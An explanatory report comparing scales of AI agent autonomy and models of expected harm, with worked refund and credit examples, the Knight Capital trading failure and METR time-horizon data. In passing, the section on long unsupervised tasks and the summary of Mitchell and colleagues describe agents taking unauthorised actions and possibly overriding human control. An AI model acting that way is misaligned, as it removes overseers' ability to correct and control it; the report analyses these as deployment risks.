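# How the Risk of Deploying an AI System Depends on Its Autonomy

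## What autonomy means for a deployed AI system

An AI system is more autonomous the more it does without a person directing, approving or checking it. A chatbot that drafts a letter, which someone then reads and sends, has little autonomy. A program that reads complaints overnight, decides which customers to refund and pays them before the office opens has much more. Such a program is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. Most agents are now built around a large language model. An organisation that puts an agent to use is its deployer, as distinct from the developer that built it, and has to decide how much the agent may do alone. It is hard to discuss whether more autonomous deployments are also more dangerous, partly because people mean different things by autonomy.

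Even "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires that a language model direct its own process and tool use. OpenAI's definition describes what the customer no longer has to do, and Anthropic's describes how the program works internally. Writers on autonomy differ in much the same way, which explains a good part of their disagreement over levels of autonomy.

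### Autonomy, capability and access

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision, the extent to which a developer intends an agent to operate without its user's involvement. With the same model, one developer might require the agent to consult its user before every action, while another lets it finish the task without consulting the user. The agent is equally capable in both cases, if capability means what a system can do at its best, regardless of how much freedom it is given. The deployer often influences autonomy too, since a company that buys an agent may be able to turn approval steps on or off.

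Access, which is also distinct from autonomy, covers the tools, accounts, data and permissions through which a system can affect the world. Feng and colleagues call something close to it "agency". The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "agency" for the capacity to pursue goals and "action space" for the tools, permissions and reachable systems. To show that access and autonomy can vary separately, Feng and colleagues imagine two agents. One can only call a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application and does large volumes of sums with nobody watching, so it has low access and high autonomy. The other has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback, so it has high access and low autonomy.

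Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rate systems on two axes, autonomy and agency, with five levels each. The agency levels describe what a system has access to do, from reasoning over supplied text, through read-only searches and editable drafts, to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. A monitor that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard all day without supervision, but cannot alter any official record, has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that can change a database record or send a formal notice, but only when an official triggers each step, has low autonomy and high agency. Safin and Balta also point out that approving an action does not make it easier to undo, so a payment that a manager approved is as hard to recover as one that nobody reviewed.

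The gap between capability and autonomy matters most inside companies. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from ExxonMobil with two five-level tables, one for what an agent can do and one for what the company allows it to do. The scheme is modeled on employees, who may be able to do a job but still need approval first. Reviewers assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest level of autonomy that makes sense. They then choose a level no higher than that, based on possible impact, reversibility and who will be accountable for mistakes.

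Some writers do not separate autonomy from capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy as how complex a task an agent can reliably handle without human help, which is a measure of capability. This usage has some basis, since there is little point in leaving an agent alone with work it cannot finish. But under this definition, a deployer who adds an approval step cannot say that the agent now has less autonomy. Feng and colleagues come close to the same usage in their proposed test of autonomy. An evaluator runs the agent alone, then gradually adds user involvement until it passes, and rates it at the level where it succeeds. This measures the least help the agent needs rather than the help a given deployment provides. Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, including the EU's AI Act,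 and found that legal definitions also consistently conflate a model's capability with the software architecture around it.

Supervision here means a person directing, approving, monitoring or interrupting a system's work. The person may have to agree before the system acts, may be able to stop it while it acts, or may read a log afterwards. Scales of autonomy differ mostly in which of these they count.

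### Undersea robots and cars

The oldest scale still in common use comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed the scale's ten levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never intended them as guidance for designers. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto, and at level 7 the computer acts and then reports. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

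Car makers have their own scale, set out by SAE, an engineering standards body, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It runs from level 0 (no driving automation) to level 5 (full driving automation), and the important division is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. From level 3 upwards, the system performs the entire driving task while it is engaged, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains. At level 3 a person must still take over on request, while at level 4 the system must operate without that help within a limited domain, such as certain roads or weather. People who apply the levels to software tend to forget that they describe features. An SAE summary, *Automated driving*, explains that one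 vehicle can operate at different levels depending on which feature is engaged.

### Scales for software agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems into five levels by how much of a program the model controls, and uses this ranking to argue against building the highest level. At the lowest level, a simple processor, the program prints the model's output, which affects nothing else. In a router, the model's output determines which of several prepared branches the program takes. In a tool call, the model chooses a function and its arguments. A multi-step agent also decides, in a loop, whether to continue and what to do next, but a human still determines which functions exist. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

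Feng and colleagues instead define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same example, a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- **Operator.** The user plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on demand.
- **Collaborator.** User and agent share a plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's part at any moment.
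- **Consultant.** The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge along the way. The user can request changes but may have no means of taking direct control.
- **Approver.** The agent comes to the user only when something blocks it, such as a login page, or when an action is consequential enough to need a signature. The user can set the conditions in advance.
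- **Observer.** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and that is all.

They placed Microsoft Copilot at the operator level as of June 2025, Gemini Deep Research at consultant and the coding agent Devin at approver.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the shortest scale. Its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) distinguishes four degrees of autonomy by how a system's output becomes an action, a typology it traces to aviation research of the 1980s. A system with no autonomy ("human support") cannot act on its output, which a person uses or ignores. With low autonomy (human in the loop), the system acts if a person agrees. With medium autonomy (human on the loop), it acts unless a person vetoes, and with high autonomy (human out of the loop), it acts without human involvement. An OECD presentation of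 the framework (2022) gives a credit-scoring system as an example of medium autonomy.

### One refund agent on five scales

Suppose an online shop sets up an agent to handle refunds. When a customer requests one, the agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy, asks for a photograph if needed, and decides whether to grant the refund. It pays refunds of $100 or less immediately. For larger refunds, it prepares the payment and waits for an employee to approve it. Every Friday, it sends a supervisor a list of the week's refunds.

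| Scale | What sets the level | Refunds up to $100 | Refunds above $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | Who decides, who must agree, who hears about it | 7: acts, then reports | 5: acts if a human approves |
| SAE, 0 to 5, by analogy | Who does the task and who watches | Nearest to 4: whole task, limited domain | No counterpart |
| Mitchell and colleagues, five levels | What the model controls in the program | Fourth: multi-step agent | Fourth: multi-step agent |
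| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | The role of the user | 4: approver | 4: approver |
| OECD, four degrees | Whether a human must agree before the action | High: out of the loop | Low: in the loop |

The agent has two levels of autonomy at once on the OECD's scale, because the scale rates each action separately. Feng and colleagues classify the whole agent, and their approver level normally includes a rule about which actions need approval. The driving scale has no level that fits the large refunds, because a car at speed cannot wait for approval.

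A small design change can move a system on one scale but not the other. Suppose the shop replaces the loop with a fixed script in which the model reads the complaint and answers only "pay" or "refuse", and ordinary code does the rest. The model drops to a router, the second-lowest level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, but the OECD degree stays high because the same small refunds still go out without human review. If the shop instead keeps the loop and has an employee approve every refund, the OECD degree for small refunds falls from high to low. The level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale stays the same, because the model's control of the program hasn't changed.

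Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services. In the shop, that is the customer, who has every reason to want the refund and no duty to supervise the agent. The table departs from this definition and uses "user" to mean the shop's staff, which is surely the sensible reading for a deployer.

Other scales would rate the refund agent differently again. Safin and Balta's access scale puts it at the top because it makes payments. A scale by the researcher Mirsky, which runs from 0 to 5, would probably put it near the middle. To reach level 3, an agent must recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a human on its own initiative. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives level 2 to agents that sent email, ran shell commands and managed files, because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. The refund agent hands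 over large claims, but only because the shop set a threshold. If it cannot recognise that a $60 claim exceeds its competence, it also stays at level 2. A higher rating on Mirsky's scale means that an agent is better at asking for help, so the ratings are not comparable with the OECD's.

### What a single number leaves out

Autonomy is several quantities, so choosing the best of these scales would not solve the problem. Two deployments at the same level can differ in how long a task lasts, how wide a range of actions the agent can take, how much authority it holds, and whether it can start other agents.

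Task length is the easiest to see. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) measures it separately as the horizon *H*, the length of the chain of actions that an agent must sustain to reach its goal. Another quantity, *A*, is the interval between the supervisor's checks. The refund agent has a short horizon of a few minutes per claim, but its supervisor checks small claims only once a week. A programming agent might spend the same week on one goal, with each day's work depending on the previous day's. Both agents go a week without a check, and both could count as "human out of the loop". But at the end of the week, the refund agent's supervisor has a list of separate decisions to review, while the programming agent's supervisor has a single long chain.

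An agent's range of actions and its authority can also change without changing its level of autonomy. If the shop raises its threshold from $100 to $10,000, refunds below the threshold stay at the same level on all five scales. If the shop lets the agent close customers' accounts as well as issue refunds, the levels need not change either.

Autonomy is also harder to judge when an agent can start other agents. Suppose the refund agent can launch a helper to question the courier about a lost parcel. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI system, so a helper that checks every step with the refund agent counts as a low-autonomy collaborator, even if no human is involved. When assessing risk, it is better to count only human involvement and treat the refund agent and its helpers as one system.

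### Failure, harm and exposure

A failure is a wrong output or action by the system, whether or not it hurts anyone. Harm is the damage that may follow, such as lost money or an injury. If the refund agent prepares a $400 payment for the wrong order and an employee rejects it, the agent has failed but done no harm.

Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its average severity. Suppose the agent wrongly pays one claim in 100, the shop recovers the money in four of every five such cases, and the remaining mistakes cost $50 on average. The probability of harm is then 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2% per claim, and the expected harm is 10 cents per claim. Because this is an average, very different risks can produce the same figure. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100,000 also comes to 10 cents.

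Exposure is the amount of use in which something could have gone wrong, measured in units such as claims, actions, deployments or miles. Incident counts mean little until they are divided by exposure. At 40,000 claims a month, the shop should expect about 80 harmful payments. A rival that reports only 20 harmful payments from 2,000 claims has a rate five times as high. The rate also depends on the unit. If an agent takes thirty actions to settle each claim, its rate per action will be one-thirtieth of its rate per claim, which gives a company that wants to look safe a reason to publish the per-action figure.

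## Why expected harm can rise or fall with autonomy

Whether more autonomy raises or lowers expected harm depends on the sizes of several effects. Mitchell and colleagues built their five-level scale to support the claim that risks to people grow as users hand over control. This is plausible because a person who checks an action can stop it. But that person can also stop the right action or approve the wrong one, and an agent that no longer waits for approval usually does more work.

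### The argument that risk rises with autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about what agents are and what good or harm they do from research papers, industry surveys, case studies, news articles and product marketing. They identified 14 values in these statements, such as accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency, and examined how moving up their autonomy scale affects each one.

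They found three patterns. Inherent risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy. A language model can state falsehoods whether it is drafting a paragraph or managing a company's purchasing. Amplified risks arise when autonomy magnifies an existing weakness. In countervailing relationships, autonomy increases both the risk and the benefit. A value can show an inherent risk together with one of the other patterns. Inaccuracy is both inherent and amplified. It leads to a wrong choice of tool at the lower levels, while in a multi-step agent one error causes the next.

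In their classification, autonomy amplifies the risks to nine of the 14 values, including safety, security and privacy. The other five are countervailing: assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability. For example, autonomy can raise or lower efficiency. An accurate agent saves more time the more it does alone, but an inaccurate one leaves more mistakes for somebody to find and fix.

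Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents, which write and run new code, mostly on grounds of security and safety. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can build in protections such as blocking communication with third parties. An agent that writes new code can open security breaches that its developers did not foresee, and might override human control altogether. Mitchell and colleagues see "no clear benefit" that would offset these risks. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by checking one warning system against another.

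This review of literature and products contains no measurements of harm at any level, so it can support a view about the direction of each risk but not its size. Nine amplified risks might each grow by 1% or tenfold. The scale also doesn't account for how closely people supervise an agent, so a coding agent that needs a developer's permission to run each script it writes would still rank near the top.

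Mitchell and colleagues also report an opposing case. Supporters of fully autonomous agents argue that building them would help us understand human intelligence, that strong AI could counterbalance human error and irrationality, and that artificial general intelligence could bring large economic gains and help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence. This reply largely fails to address human error, the point that matters most for expected harm.

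*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) takes the same side but defines a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. It answers the objection that humans are a bottleneck by saying that removing people would deprive them of a meaningful contribution and reduce their autonomy. Those may be good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't show that people prevent more harm than they cause. The paper also cites the OECD's count of AI incidents, which stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose from February 2023 to more than 600. But the count isn't adjusted for the use of AI, which was also growing quickly after the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier.

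### A formula for expected loss

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) separates how often a system fails from what happens after it fails. Let F be a failure, H harm, S the severity of the harm and A the level of automation, from 0 to 1. A is close to what this report calls autonomy, since it reflects who decides, how easily a person can override the system and how quickly anyone detects a failure.

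If there is no loss without harm, the expected loss per decision is simply the expected harm, which in this notation is:

expected loss = P(H) × E[S | H]

Harm can occur either when the system has failed or when it has not:

P(H) = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) + P(no F | A) × P(H | no F, A)

Srivastava and Sah then make two assumptions. The first is that harm requires a failure of the system, which makes the second half of the sum zero. The other is that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails, so that P(F | A) is simply P(F). This gives their formula:

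**expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]**

The middle term is the propagation probability, the chance that a failure leads to harm before anyone stops it. If every failed output that the system carries out does harm, this probability equals the chance that the system carries out a given failed output. A deployer can influence it with approval steps, faster detection or an off switch, without changing the model.

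Srivastava and Sah give an invented example of a lender that processes 1,000 credit applications a month. The model fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000 on average. With high automation, 85% of failures get through, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $1,275 per application. With human reviewers, only 15% get through, and the expected loss falls to $225. The reviewers therefore reduce expected losses by $1,050,000 a month, far more than their cost if it is $100,000.

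The same formula gives a condition for the cheapest level of automation. Total cost is the direct cost of running the system, plus the cost of human oversight, plus the expected loss. In the model, the first two costs fall as automation rises. The deployer should therefore keep adding automation until the saving from a little more of it equals the extra expected loss:

marginal saving = P(F) × E[S | H] × (increase in P(H | F, A) per unit of A)

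The best level of autonomy is lower when failures are more frequent or more severe, or when the propagation probability rises more steeply with autonomy. A deployer who bears only part of the loss will choose a level that is too high for everyone else.

The condition reliably identifies the level with the lowest total cost only if the curves have the right shape. Srivastava and Sah assume that costs and the propagation probability are convex in A, so each further step of automation adds at least as much risk as the step before. They also list a logistic curve and a threshold as possible shapes for the propagation probability, and neither is convex throughout. With either shape, the point that satisfies the condition could have a higher total cost than the points near it, so a deployer would have to compare total costs across the whole range.

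*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a similar model that is easier to put numbers into. Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of reviewing an action, and *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action when almost everything else is reviewed. The harm per unreviewed action rises from *h* as *a* increases, at a rate set by β, because errors spread through other unreviewed actions. When *h* is less than *c*, the share that minimizes the combined cost of review and harm is (*c* − *h*) / (2β*h*), up to a maximum of 1. In the paper's example, a low-stakes agent whose harm per action is about a third of the review cost should take 78% of its actions without review. The share drops to 8% if harm is 80% of the review cost, and to zero if harm exceeds the review cost. These figures illustrate a conceptual model and are not estimates from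 data.

In both models, less human review can only increase the harm from a given action, because both leave out the possibility that a reviewer makes things worse.

### When failure rates and severity change with autonomy

Srivastava and Sah defend the assumption of a constant failure rate by noting that one team often develops and validates a model before another decides how to deploy it. But they acknowledge that the assumption could be wrong for several reasons. A company might test a system more thoroughly because nobody will be checking its work, which would lower the failure rate. A highly automated system might handle more decisions and meet more unusual cases, which would raise the rate. Longer tasks without a check also give an agent more opportunities to make mistakes and build on them.

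The severity of failures probably changes with autonomy too. Srivastava and Sah say that an agent's failures may compound over several actions before anyone detects them, making the eventual harm larger as well as more likely. Review also affects which failures cause harm. If the employee who approves refunds catches a $4,000 mistake but misses a $15 one, the average harmful failure is small. Removing the employee raises that average, even if the agent makes the same mistakes.

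The formula still holds if the failure rate, propagation probability and severity can all depend on A, but loss no longer has to rise with automation. Suppose a change doubles the propagation probability, while better testing cuts the failure rate by two-thirds and severity stays the same. Expected loss per action then falls by a third. Srivastava and Sah's calculation of how loss responds to automation includes only the change in propagation, because they assume that automation does not affect the failure rate or severity.

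In the credit example, the less supervised system would have the lower expected loss per application if its failure rate were below about 0.53% instead of 3%. That improvement would be hard but not absurd, and whether a lender can achieve it depends on the system.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that lost hundreds of millions of dollars on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement between the firm and the US securities regulator, describes the loss in detail. Knight used an automated router to send customers' orders to stock exchanges. The router was conventional software with no language model, but it acted at high speed without human approval.

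Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. On the missed server, the flag still activated Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signaled when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg, so the function kept buying and selling after orders were complete. The router produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes.

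Srivastava and Sah set the $440 million loss approximately equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, where P(F) is the probability of failure, 0.9 is the automation level and $500 million is the estimated maximum exposure. From this they infer that the probability of failure was about 98% per deployment of new software.

This inference is wrong because the formula gives an expected loss, averaged over all the occasions on which something could have gone wrong, whereas $440 million is what Knight lost on one occasion when something did. Even if only one deployment in 500 would have failed this way, Knight would still have lost $440 million on the day of the failure. Estimating the failure probability requires knowing how many comparable deployments Knight had made and how many had failed, which we can't learn from a single disaster chosen for study because it was a disaster. The 98% figure would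 also mean that nearly every software update at Knight was about to fail, which is hard to reconcile with the firm's years of updating its software.

Using 0.9 is a separate mistake. It is a score for how automated the system was, but the formula requires the probability that a failure leads to harm. Srivastava and Sah distinguish the two elsewhere. In their credit example, an automation level of 0.9 goes with a propagation probability of 0.85, and a level of 0.1 with 0.15. The score is also doubtful. Their rule is to take the highest of three ratings, and a system that makes the decision alone rates 1 for decision authority, so a router they describe as fully autonomous in executing orders should score 1.

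Finally, $500 million is an estimate of the maximum exposure, but the formula requires average severity. Knight's losses from trading errors varied widely. In October 2011, another of its systems generated quotes from leftover test data, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. The result is also sensitive to the figure used for the 2012 loss. The SEC put that loss at over $460 million, which gives an impossible failure probability of 102% in the same calculation.

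Srivastava and Sah also estimate that closer oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83%. This estimate depends on their assumption that oversight would have reduced the propagation probability from 0.9 to 0.15, but they have no data for either probability. The 83% doesn't depend on the 98%.

The SEC's account supports the more limited claim that a fast system can turn a small error into a huge loss when nothing stops it. But Knight lacked more than human involvement. People made the original mistake, and they did not act on 97 automated emails, sent before the market opened, that referred to the error. Senior staff saw the positions building up, but the monitoring tool ran late and didn't display the limits. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated the old function there too. According to the SEC, a second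 person checking the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the event. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. An automatic cutoff would have reduced the harm without anyone having to approve a trade.

### From 200 actions a day to 2,000

Srivastava and Sah's credit example keeps the number of decisions fixed. In practice, removing an approval step often increases that number because the agent no longer has to wait for a person. The invented example below isolates this effect.

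Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, and an employee must approve each one. The agent fails on 1% of them, the employee catches 80% of the failures, and each uncaught failure costs $100. On average, the agent fails twice a day and 0.4 of those failures go uncaught, so the expected loss is $40 a day, or $0.20 per action.

The company then drops the approval step. The agent now takes 2,000 actions a day, and automatic checks and later corrections catch only 30% of failures in time. The third row of the table shows the same arrangement with an agent that fails a tenth as often.

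| Arrangement | Actions a day | Failure rate | Failures caught | Expected loss a day | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With approval | 200 | 1% | 80% | $40 | $0.20 |
| Without approval | 2,000 | 1% | 30% | $1,400 | $0.70 |
| Without approval, better agent | 2,000 | 0.1% | 30% | $140 | $0.07 |

With the original agent, the daily loss is 35 times as high as under human approval, because the agent takes ten times as many actions and the loss per action is 3.5 times as high now that a smaller share of failures is caught. With the better agent, the loss per action is about a third of what it was under human approval, but the daily loss is still 3.5 times as high. The unsupervised agent would have to fail no more than once in 350 actions to match the original loss per action, and no more than once in 3,500 to match the original daily loss.

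The better agent is safer per action, but the company now causes more harm in total. Which figure is more useful depends on what would have happened to the other 1,800 actions. If nobody would have taken them, they are new sources of harm, and their benefits have to justify an extra $100 a day. If employees had been doing them by hand, the harm from the employees' mistakes belongs in the comparison. Suppose employees make one uncaught $100 mistake in every 200 actions. Their 1,800 actions then cost $900 a day, and the old arrangement as a whole costs $940. The better agent reduces that to $140, and it would cause less harm than the old arrangement as long as employees made more than one such mistake in 1,800 actions. The original agent, at $1,400 a day, would still be worse than the employees.

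The averages also don't show how failures are distributed over time. An agent that fails independently on 1% of its actions will fail about 20 times on most days. An agent with a hidden fault might work perfectly for 99 days and then fail on all 2,000 actions on the hundredth, and Knight's router failed in this second way. Both agents have an expected loss of $1,400 a day, but the second loses $140,000 at once. A person approving each action would probably notice the fault long before the two-thousandth failure, and the slower pace would leave time to stop the agent. If a company could not survive the bad day, the cost per failure is no longer a constant $100, and the expected loss is higher than the simple multiplication gives.

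### When more autonomy lowers expected harm

More autonomy can lower expected harm, especially when the system fails less often than the person it replaces, whether that person did the work or reviewed it. Reviewers catch some of the system's failures, but they also overrule some of its correct decisions. Srivastava and Sah's formula leaves out the harm from overruling correct decisions because it assumes that harm occurs only when the system has failed.

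Whether a reviewer helps depends heavily on how often the system fails. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of failures and wrongly changes 0.5% of correct actions, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. In 10,000 actions with a 1% failure rate, the reviewer prevents 80 failures and introduces about 50, so the review is worthwhile. If the failure rate drops to 0.1%, the same reviewer prevents only 8 failures and still introduces about 50, so the review does more harm than good. If wrongly blocking an action does far less harm than wrongly taking it, as with a refund that the customer can request again, review remains worthwhile at lower failure rates.

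*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When the AI alone was better than the human alone, the combination performed worse than the AI (Hedges' *g* = −0.54, where *g* is the difference in standard deviations). When the human was better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46).

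Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which adding a person to the AI raised the error rate on one task and lowered it on another, though the design was the same. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was wrong 27% of the time, people alone 45%, and people using the AI 31%. In classifying birds, the AI alone was again wrong 27% of the time, but people alone were wrong 19% of the time and people using the AI 10%. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

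These results measure performance rather than harm, and a system that makes fewer errors could still make more harmful ones. The poor results may also partly reflect how researchers ran the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned whether decisions had been correct. Human–AI combinations tended to do better than the better of the human or AI alone with this feedback (*g* = 0.12) and worse without it (*g* = −0.17), though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The loss was clearer when participants received explanations from the AI but no feedback (*g* = −0.31). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so feedback may not have caused these differences. Still, a deployer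 whose reviewers are doing badly should consider telling them how their past decisions turned out before concluding that the agent would do better alone.

A reviewer's performance can also decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that extended use of AI erodes the attention and skill people need to supervise it. If they are right, the 80% catch rate in the example might not last, which weakens the earlier advice to keep people in control. A worse reviewer makes autonomy look better by comparison, but it doesn't make removing the reviewer safe, because the agent's own failures remain as harmful as before.

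The need for speed can also favour autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends human involvement where wrong decisions could do serious harm, but notes that some decisions happen too quickly for it. In those cases, waiting for approval can cause harm. For example, a system that stops trading when losses pass a limit is useful because it doesn't wait for a person to understand what has gone wrong. The actions for which autonomy most clearly reduces harm are often like this one: they stop or slow something, and do little harm if they turn out to be unnecessary.

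Autonomy can also remove people from danger. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that robots could defuse bombs or work in hazardous factories. A robot that fails more often than a human technician may still reduce expected harm if its failures destroy equipment while the technician's failures kill people. Driverless cars are a harder case because other people share the road with them. Whether they reduce expected harm depends on how often human drivers crash in similar conditions.

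A deployer can give an agent different levels of autonomy for different parts of its work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving AI only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better, but only three of the experiments they reviewed assigned separate subtasks to the human and the AI in advance. In those three, the combinations did better on average than either human or AI alone (*g* = 0.22), though with so few results the effect could easily be zero or negative. The refund agent's $100 threshold also divides the work, but by the cost of a mistake. The shop would also need to know which claims the agent judges better than its staff do, and a $60 claim with a forged photograph may be harder to judge than a $400 claim for a parcel that never left the warehouse.

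## Errors and overstepping in long unsupervised tasks

A person who checks each step of a task stops bad actions and keeps one mistake from becoming the basis for the next. An agent that works for hours without a check has neither protection. It also has more opportunities to do things that nobody authorised, and it can do them even while completing the task correctly.

### How errors add up between checks

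Suppose a task takes 100 steps, all of which must be right, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent's chance of completing the task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%, but on a 1,000-step task it falls back to about 37%.

Intermediate checks slow this decline. If a reviewer checks the 99% agent's work only at the end, and the agent has to start over after any error, it needs an average of about 273 steps to produce one correct result. If the reviewer checks every ten steps and the agent repeats only the last ten when there is an error, the average falls to about 111. These figures assume that the reviewer catches every error and that the agent can redo the work without consequences. Some errors can't be undone so easily. For example, a payment sent to the wrong person at step 4 may be unrecoverable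 by the check at step 10.

An agent can also correct itself. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of them before they matter, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind, and the 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. But the agent needs some sign that it has made a mistake. A programming agent gets one when a test fails, while an agent writing a market report may get none.

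Errors in real tasks are not independent. An agent that misreads the request at step 2 of a 100-step task may carry out the remaining 98 steps correctly and still produce something useless.

### METR's time horizon

Steps are hard to count consistently across different kinds of work, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR introduced this measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

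METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses estimates instead. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

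A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would also treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. A shop's refund agent could therefore run unsupervised for a year with a horizon of a few minutes.

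In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and it was now doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth in time horizons is better established than the exact figures. In early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason for the wide range is that few long tasks have measured human times. The January version of METR's test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the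 data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

### From 50% to 99% reliability

Few deployers would leave an agent alone with work that it gets wrong half the time. To estimate horizons at higher reliability, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model in 2025 that treats an agent's success like radioactive decay. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, so the 50% horizon is a half-life. If *h* is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

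P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

With a half-life of 27 hours, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes. A deployer who can accept only one failure in 100 would have to limit tasks to about one-seventieth of the half-life.

METR's measured time horizons at 80% success are shorter than Ord's constant-failure-rate model predicts. In August 2025, METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. METR's fitted curve is flatter than Ord's, so success starts to fall on shorter tasks but falls more slowly on very long ones.

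The table applies both curves to a 27-hour horizon. The right-hand column is based on the assumption that the latest models have a curve of the same shape as GPT-5's, so its 80% and 99% figures are extrapolations, not METR's measurements.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Curve shaped like GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

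METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending a smooth curve to 99% is also a problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Both 99% figures in the table fall in that range. If the same pattern holds for the latest models, a small change in reliability could move the 99% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

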